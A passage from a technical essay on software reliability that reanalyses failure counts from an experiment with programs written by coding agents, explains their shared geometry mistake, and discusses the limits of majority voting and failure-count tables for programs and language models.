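the same as the paper's figure. With 17 programs failing on the block the average would be about 119, and with 19 it would be about 144.

The block and the ten other inputs account for 419 × 18 + 10 × 2 = 7,562 failures. The remaining 11,035 failures must each have occurred on an input where only one program failed. Subtracting the inputs with failures from the total gives the number with none.

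| Programs that failed (k) | Expected if independent | Inputs (n_k), derived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 981,519 | 988,536 |
| 1 | 18,366 | 11,035 |
| 2 | 115 | 10 |
| 3 to 17 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 18 | practically 0 | 419 |
| 19 to 48 | practically 0 | 0 |

These counts are derived, and the failure matrix would be better evidence. The Shape of Code post lists 426 coincident failures for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. Its expected numbers are also higher than the paper's, and it does not explain the differences. The post may use a different release of the data. The paper's totals are all consistent with a block of 419.

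The correlations provide a separate check. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that fail on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen programs with identical failures would form 120 such pairs, and the two programs that fail on the same ten inputs would add one more. Most of the other details come from the paper's percentiles and its correlations between languages.

| Programs | Fail on the block of 419? | Other failures | Languages |
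|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | No | None | 7 Pascal, 11 Python, 9 Rust |
| 16 | Yes | None | 4 Pascal, 4 Python, 8 Rust |
| 1 | Yes | About 550 | Pascal |
| 1 | Yes | 10,050 | Python |
| 1 | No | About 435 | Python |
| 2 | No | 10, the same for both | 1 Pascal, 1 Python |

### Why the z-value is lowest for the whole pool

The paper's test for independence gives a z-value of 29 for all 48 programs, but 81 for the Python programs alone, 187 for Rust and 253 for Pascal. Oddly, the whole pool looks closer to independent than any of its parts. Ron and colleagues say this is because the pool is more varied than the programs in one language. The count table gives a more specific explanation.

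One Python program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. If failures were independent, it would often fail on the same inputs as other programs by chance, and it accounts for about 84 of the 115 coincident failures expected in the pool. Without it, the expected number would be about 31. The observed number would still be 429, because 17 other programs fail on the block, so the z-value would rise from 29 to 72. The evidence against independence would look much stronger, even though the coincident failures would be the same.

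The rest of the difference arises because the test counts an input once, whether 2 or 18 programs fail on it. Each additional program that fails on the block raises the expected number but leaves the observed number at 419. Pascal has the highest z-value partly because it has the fewest failing programs.

The z-value also combines two opposite departures from chance. Exactly two programs failed together on ten inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent, while 18 failed together on 419 inputs, compared with none expected. Knight and Leveson's counts fell gradually, from 551 inputs with two failures to two inputs with eight. A single spike at 18 looks more like one mistake repeated in many programs.

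### A circle that is too large

Ron and colleagues read the code of the failing programs and found that mistake. Most of the problems were in conditions 9 and 14 of the specification. Condition 9 is met if the data include three points, a set number of places apart in the list, that cannot fit within or on a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 requires the same and also requires three points that can fit in a second circle.

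To answer, a program needs the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many programs calculated the *circumscribed circle* instead, the one that passes through all three. Its radius is

r = abc / (4 · area),

where a, b and c are the sides of the triangle. If every angle is less than 90 degrees, the two circles are the same. If one angle is larger, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumscribed circle is too big.

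The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses all three. The sides are 10, √26 and √26 and the area is 5, so the circumscribed circle has a radius of 10 × 26 / 20 = 13. If the specified radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they do not.

The mistake rarely matters because condition 9 is met as soon as any three eligible points fail to fit. A flat triangle can change the answer only if every other eligible set of three fits. That may also explain why the Rust programs never failed condition 2, which applies the same test to consecutive points. Condition 2 usually has more sets of three to examine, so another set is more likely to meet it.

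Human programmers have made the same mistake. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) describes a formal check of code that Syracuse University students had written for this specification, and their code always used the circumscribed circle. The experiment cannot show whether the models learned the error from human code or the problem itself makes the error likely.

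Ron and colleagues say the shared failures point to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. "Hard" fits the block of 419 better than "ambiguous". The specification requires a check of whether three points can be contained in a circle. That has only one sensible meaning, but a programmer needs some geometry to see that the circumscribed circle is wrong. The reference program is unlikely to be at fault, because 30 of the 48 programs agreed with it on every input in the block and the geometry supports them.

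The ten inputs on which two programs failed are more doubtful. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro tested whether an angle was less than π − ε by comparing the complementary angle with π + ε. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the task compares numbers to only six significant digits, so the tests can disagree when an angle is almost exactly at the limit. The two programs with ten failures each probably used the complementary angle.

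ORA objected to treating such disagreements as faults. If two methods are equally reasonable and the reference program uses one, every program that uses the other will seem to fail on the same borderline inputs. ORA suggested running the reference program several times with small random changes to the numbers it compares, and accepting any answer it gives. This is sensible, but the independence assumption would still have failed in both experiments. In this one, the change might remove ten of the 429 coincident failures. In the 1986 experiment, four programs had the rounding problem that ORA discussed, because they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson found that this made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

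### Languages and agents

Changing the programming language did little to prevent the circle mistake. By the derived figures, 5 of 13 Pascal programs, 5 of 18 Python programs and 8 of 17 Rust programs fail on the block, and differences this large could easily be due to chance. This agrees with Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who concluded from their analysis of correlated failures that minor changes to the way programmers work would not prevent many such failures.

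The choice of agent may matter more. Ron and colleagues report that programs from different agents still have overlapping failures. Among pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 had identical failures, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. But this comparison leaves out programs that never failed, including all 11 Codex programs.

If the 27 flawless programs had been distributed at random among the 48, the chance that all 11 Codex programs would be flawless is about 1 in 1,700. That figure overstates the evidence, because any of the five agents could have stood out and programs by related models tend to resemble each other. The result is still a good reason to test whether some agents consistently avoid the circle mistake.

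### What voting gains

Voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for three. For larger groups, only the block contributes failures, because two failing programs cannot outvote the rest of a group of five or more. A random group of five includes at least three of the 18 programs 26.6 percent of the time, which gives 0.266 × 419 = 111 failures per million inputs.

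| Programs voting | Coding agents, failures per million | Knight and Leveson, failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 702 |
| 3 | 131 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 111 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 95 | 2.7 |

The agents' programs do worse than the students' in groups, even though they are better individually. If three programs with the agents' error rates failed independently, their majority vote would be wrong about 0.3 times per million. Shared failures make the actual rate more than 400 times higher, compared with 33 times higher for the students. Of an average program's 387 failures, about 230 are shared with no other program and 157 are in the block. Voting removes all the unshared failures but only lowers the number in the block to 131.

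Most of the improvement from voting comes from outvoting one bad program. Without the Python program that failed 10,469 times, a single program would average 173 failures and a triple would average 123. Voting would then cut failures by less than a third, instead of by two thirds.

Of the 17,296 triples, 5,406 fail on all 419 inputs in the block, 46 fail on ten inputs, and the other 11,844 never fail, so no triple actually has the average of 131 failures. If a manager picks three programs at random, there is a 31 percent chance that most of them contain the circle mistake, only slightly better than the 37.5 percent chance for a single program. Taking one program in each language does not help, because such triples would average 133 failures, about the same as the 131 for all triples.

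A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because 30 of them are right throughout the block. A vote among any 37 or more would also have been right, because the 18 programs with the mistake would be fewer than half. That is a lot of programs to run to avoid one geometrical error, given that 27 of the 48 made no mistakes.

Running a few programs side by side during testing would take fewer resources. Three programs chosen at random have a 72 percent chance of including at least one with the circle mistake and one without it, in which case they will disagree on every input in the block. By the 3/T rule, about 7,200 random inputs give a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the block. An engineer who investigates that disagreement can correct the mistake in every program. Ron and colleagues suggest similar future work that would use shared failures to automatically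 find and refine unclear parts of a specification.

### Two indices that disagree

The common summary numbers give very different impressions of this pool.

| | Coding agents | Coding agents if independent | Knight and Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised diversity | 0.853 | 0.9997 | 0.982 |
| Coincident failure diversity | 0.987 | 0.9999 | 0.994 |
| Effective votes | 6.1 of 48 | 48 | 18.5 of 27 |

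Coincident failure diversity is close to its maximum of 1 because it gives equal weight to every input on which any program failed. There are 11,464 such inputs, and 96 percent of them each caused only one program to fail. The block makes up less than 4 percent of these inputs, so it barely affects the average.

Generalised diversity starts from a randomly chosen failure instead of a randomly chosen input. Each input in the block contributes 18 failures, so the block accounts for 7,542 of the 18,597 failures, or 41 percent. After a failure in the block, a program chosen at random from the other 47 also fails with probability 17/47, or 36 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.147, almost exactly the amount by which generalised diversity falls short of 1.

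Someone choosing programs by either index would want to keep the worst one, because removing it would lower generalised diversity from 0.85 to 0.70 and coincident failure diversity from 0.99 to 0.90. Both indices count its thousands of solitary failures as diversity, even though the average triple does slightly better without it.

### How far the result extends

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among programs written by agents is a useful engineering strategy, and they call their result the strongest evidence for it so far. The experiment shows that voting protects well against a single bad program, but it gives much less support to the idea that a small group of agents can correct a misunderstanding that many of them share.

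The researchers acknowledge that they tested a single specification and took one program from each combination of agent, model and language. Another run could produce different mistakes. The specification has also been in print since 1986, so the models may have seen it, or programs written for it, during training.

The largest uncertainty is how common the circle mistake is among agents in general. A million inputs determine the size of the block to within about 10 percent, but the estimate of how many agents fail on it comes from only 48 programs. Even if the programs were independent draws, 18 failures out of 48 would be compatible with a true share from 24 to 53 percent. Because that range extends past one half, a larger vote among new programs would probably remove these failures but could make them more likely.

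## What the counts cannot show

In the experiment with coding agents, the same 18 programs failed on all 419 inputs in the block, so each triple lost the vote on all of them or on none. If a different random 18 had failed on each input, the count table would be identical, but almost every triple would have lost between about 110 and 150 votes. The average number of votes lost per triple is 131 in both cases.

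### Which versions failed

Adding up a row of the failure matrix discards which versions failed. Suppose five versions are tested on 100 inputs. On three of the inputs exactly one version fails, and on the other 97 none does. Version A may have failed all three times, giving it an error rate of 3 percent while the other four made no mistakes. Or A, B and C may have failed once each. In both cases the count table has n_1 = 3 and the average error rate is 0.6 percent, but only the first case gives a reason to replace A.

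Publishing each version's error rate would separate these two cases, but sometimes that is not enough. Here are two pools of five versions in which two inputs cause failures:

| | Pool P | Pool Q |
|---|---|---|
| First input | A and B fail | A and C fail |
| Second input | C and D fail | B and D fail |

Both pools have n_2 = 2. In both, A, B, C and D fail once each, and E never fails. Yet a vote among A, B and E is wrong on the first input in pool P and always right in pool Q. Only the failure matrix distinguishes the two pools, so testers should keep it and, if possible, publish it.

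The theory has the same gap. Eckhardt and Lee compared their model to hardware reliability prediction, where an engineer wants to know the reliability of one particular device but usually has to estimate it from tests of others of the same type. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that the early models describe a randomly chosen pair of versions "on average", and sets out to predict the reliability of a specific pair instead.

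An average can also hide a version that is more accurate than the vote. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, simulated five versions that failed independently and were right 35.7, 52.2, 65.8, 75.9 and 81.9 percent of the time. A majority vote was right 73.5 percent of the time. The count table would show voting as a clear improvement on the average of 62.3 percent, but the best version alone was more accurate than the vote.

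### Whether the wrong answers match

A *plurality vote* picks the answer with the most votes, even if it has no majority. When there are more than two possible answers, this vote can be right even if most of the versions fail. In the first five-version pool, C, D and E fail on input 6. If all three give the same wrong answer, it beats the correct one by three votes to two. If they give three different wrong answers, the correct answer wins with two votes. The failure count is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the vote is right.

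When most classifiers are wrong, the formula for the average majority vote counts a failure whether they give the same wrong answer or different ones, so it gives only an upper limit on how often a plurality vote fails. The true rate depends on how many classifiers give each wrong answer.

McAllister and colleagues give an example with 11 versions and three possible outputs. If five versions are right and the other six split evenly between the two wrong outputs, the plurality is correct although most versions have failed. They also proved a result for versions that fail independently and whose wrong outputs are all equally likely. With enough such versions, a plurality vote is almost always right if each version is right more than 1/r of the time, where r is the number of possible outputs. With four outputs, being right 30 percent of the time is enough. But they warned that one especially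 likely wrong output has the same effect as reducing the number of possible outputs. If every failing version picks it, the vote is in effect between two outputs, and each version must be right more than half the time.

Language models may be close to that extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of this agreement may be automatic. If the figure is the average share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model fails counts as 100 percent, and questions that two models fail would average 67 percent even if both chose wrong options at random.

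| | Questions right, of 305 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 227 | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 257 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 276 | 90.5% |
| At least one model | 300 | 98.4% |

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting would help someone who did not know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is therefore too strong. They are right that the vote is less accurate because the models fail together. If models with these error rates failed independently, a majority of the 15 would be right on about 98 percent of the questions.

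At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the models collectively know the answer to nearly every question. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). On 22 of the questions, only one, two or three models were right, fewer than the 3.75 expected from guessing.

Matching wrong answers also limit how much voting helps when one model answers a question repeatedly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time. If it gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, a plurality vote over many of its answers will almost always be wrong. If its wrong answers are instead spread evenly over three options, at 20 percent each, the vote will almost always be right, even though the model's chance of failing is 60 percent in both cases. *Multi-agent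 Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 models that mostly answered without reasoning first. On competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 29.7 percent with one attempt to 47.1 percent with 30, but plurality voting captured almost none of that gain.

To predict a plurality vote, the tester should store the answers and record two numbers for each input: how many versions are right, and how many give the most common wrong answer. The vote is right when the first number is larger, and tied when they are equal. Predicting a vote among only some of the versions requires the stored answers.

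Testing whether two versions share a misconception requires a chance baseline. Kim and colleagues used one third for questions with four options, because two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. But one third is too low when one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If 70 percent of wrong answers go to one option, 20 percent to another and 10 percent to the last, two unrelated models that both fail will agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 percent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match. The correction helps explain why two models agree, but it doesn't affect the outcome of a vote, which depends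 on the raw agreement.

### Pools larger than the one tested

A count table from N versions determines only the first N moments of difficulty, so tasks that would behave very differently with more versions can fit the same table. In one such task, the coin-flip task, difficulty is 0.5 on 20 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. In another, the trap task, difficulty is 1 on 4/85 of inputs (4.7 percent) and 1/18 on the rest, so every version fails on the same few inputs and each seldom fails on the others.

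A single version fails on 10 percent of inputs in both tasks. Two versions both fail with probability

0.2 × 0.5² = 5% in the coin-flip task, and

4/85 × 1² + 81/85 × (1/18)² = 5% in the trap task.

The two-version count tables are therefore identical, but the tasks differ as soon as a third version joins.

| | Coin-flip task | Trap task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of two versions fails | 85% | 85% |
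| One of two fails | 10% | 10% |
| Both fail | 5% | 5% |
| All three of three fail | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| A vote among three fails | 10% | 5.6% |
| All ten of ten fail | 0.02% | 4.7% |

With ten versions, inputs on which every version fails are about 240 times as common in the trap task as in the coin-flip task. But a vote among three versions fails nearly twice as often in the coin-flip task, where it is no better than a single version.

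Testing the same two versions on a billion more inputs would only measure the same three percentages more precisely. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. One of their examples is a record of whether each of a million people caught flu in each of five years. The record gives good estimates of the first five moments of people's risk of infection, but no information beyond them, however many people it includes.

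*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) covers the same limit for repeated attempts by one language model and shows how to calculate the full range of possibilities. For the two-version table above, the coin-flip and trap tasks are the two extremes, so the all-fail rate for ten versions can range from 0.02 to 4.7 percent. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) derives similar limits for majority votes. Applied to this table, Liu's formulas give a failure rate of 5.6 to 10 percent for three voters and 0 to 20 percent for a very large number. The second range is so wide because the outcome of a very large vote depends on whether each input's difficulty is above or below one half.

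Running a third version narrows the range. If all three fail on 3.5 percent of inputs, the all-fail rate for ten versions must be between 0.33 and 2.9 percent. Occasionally a third version determines that rate exactly. For example, if all three fail on exactly 2.5 percent, only the coin-flip task fits the counts.

With real data, the range of possible answers can be even wider. Singh and Singh used a public collection of 10,000 attempts at each problem to see what a smaller test would have shown. For Llama-3-70B on 128 competition mathematics problems, they asked how often 1,000 attempts at a problem would all fail. A count table based on 16 attempts per problem allowed any answer from 0.003 to 7.6 percent, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 3.1 and 3.2 percent, and the full data gave 3.1 percent.

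Researchers often fit a curve to get a single forecast instead. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, rightly checks its forecasts against 10,000 withheld attempts per problem, but accurate forecasts on some tasks do not guarantee accurate forecasts on others. Singh and Singh fitted a common model, the beta-binomial, which assumes that difficulty follows a smooth curve from a particular family. On grade-school mathematics, it forecast that 1,000 attempts would all fail on 0.001 percent of problems, while the estimate from the full data was about 0.2 percent. Nearly all of that 0.2 percent came from one problem, which the language model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time, so the smooth curve missed the exception. Singh and Singh recommend reporting measured rates, possible ranges and forecasts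 separately.

Even the ranges apply only if the new versions come from the same population as the tested ones, because each development method has its own difficulty function in Littlewood and Miller's model. A count table for five classifiers from one family therefore can't be used to bound the behavior of a classifier from another family. To learn where the new classifier fails, the tester has to run it on the same inputs and add a column to the failure matrix.

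### Inputs outside the test

Changing how often each kind of input occurs can change which system is best. In the first five-version pool, the majority vote fails on inputs 3 and 6, and version B on its own fails on inputs 3 and 8, so both have an error rate of 20 percent. Suppose each input represents a kind of case, and two offices receive these kinds in different proportions.

| | Test | First office | Second office |
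|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases like input 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of cases like input 6 | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Share of cases like input 8 | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| **Majority vote fails** | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| **Version B fails** | 20% | 28% | 12% |

The first office should use the vote and the second should use B, although neither system has changed. The overall count table cannot produce these figures because it does not record which inputs had each failure count. The tester needs a separate table for each kind of input and the share of each kind in real use.

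The Colombian questions show how much the mix of inputs can matter. The models' average accuracy was 81 percent on labor law and 71 percent on both administrative and procedural law. A lawyer who asked only about administrative law would get about 1.5 times as many wrong answers from an average model as one who asked the same number of questions about labor law. Eckhardt and Lee describe the extreme case, in which the same program is perfectly reliable if users never send it the inputs it fails on and completely unreliable if they send only those.

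Reweighting works only for kinds of input that the test includes. If a kind makes up one in 10,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The tester then has no failure rate to weight. One rare kind may matter little, but there can be many. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found were of the rarest type, each causing a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Adding extra examples of a rare kind and weighting them by use solves the problem, as with the noisy recordings, but only if the tester knows that the kind exists.

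The order of inputs can also matter, but the counts don't record it. A driving system that misreads ten of 1,000 video frames may cope if the mistakes are scattered but could crash if they are consecutive, and the count table is the same in both cases. In their model of a reactor's safety system, Littlewood and colleagues address this by treating all the sensor readings during an emergency as a single input. A tester can do the same by scoring whole drives, conversations or emergencies instead of separate moments.

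Deliberately chosen inputs are a harder problem because no usage distribution describes them. Random inputs rarely trigger the coding agents' circle mistake, but someone who knew about it could send only inputs that do. A vote among three programs with the mistake would then fail every time. Measuring this risk takes a different kind of test, in which people or programs search for inputs that defeat the system and record how long the search takes and how many versions each input defeats. An input that makes every version fail is a serious weakness if an attacker can find it in an hour, even if it would never turn up in a million random tests.

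### What a failure costs

Every failure adds one to the count, however much harm it does. Suppose three classifiers examine 1,000 medical scans for tumors and all three fail on ten. Those ten could all be missed tumors, which leave patients untreated, or all be false alarms, which send healthy people for an unnecessary second scan. The count table has n_3 = 10 either way, even if a missed tumor does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

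A simple remedy is to make a separate count table for each type of mistake. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) does this for the mistakes that four language models shared on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 items. The study divides these into items where the models attributed a feature to a script that lacks it and items where they failed to recognize a real feature.

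Separate tables are essential when the combined system treats the two types of failure differently. In the nuclear plant with two shutdown programs, for example, the system misses an emergency only if both programs miss it, but either program can cause a false alarm. Suppose that in a test, exactly one program misses the emergency on 20 inputs and both miss it on one. On other inputs, exactly one program raises a false alarm 20 times and both do so once. The system will miss one emergency and cause 21 unnecessary shutdowns. Neither number could be worked out from a single table with n_1 = 40 and n_2 = 2.

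What a system should do when its versions disagree also depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. McAllister and colleagues suggest choosing at random when two answers tie for the most votes, since this will be right half the time if one of them is correct. They note that this makes sense if a wrong answer and no answer are equally bad. If a wrong answer is instead c times as bad as no answer, guessing has an average loss of c/2 and declining has a loss of 1, so the system should decline whenever c is greater than 2.

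Declining to answer helps only if the system can identify doubtful answers, and models do not always have low confidence in the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 12 difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence in the shared wrong answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human expert would probably have let most of these through. To measure the effect of such a rule, the tester can record each version's confidence, apply the rule and make a new count table from the answers that would still reach a user.

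People may disagree about how serious each type of mistake is. A bank may care most about loans that go unpaid, while an applicant cares most about being wrongly refused. If the tester publishes a table for each type of mistake, both can apply their own weights to the same results.
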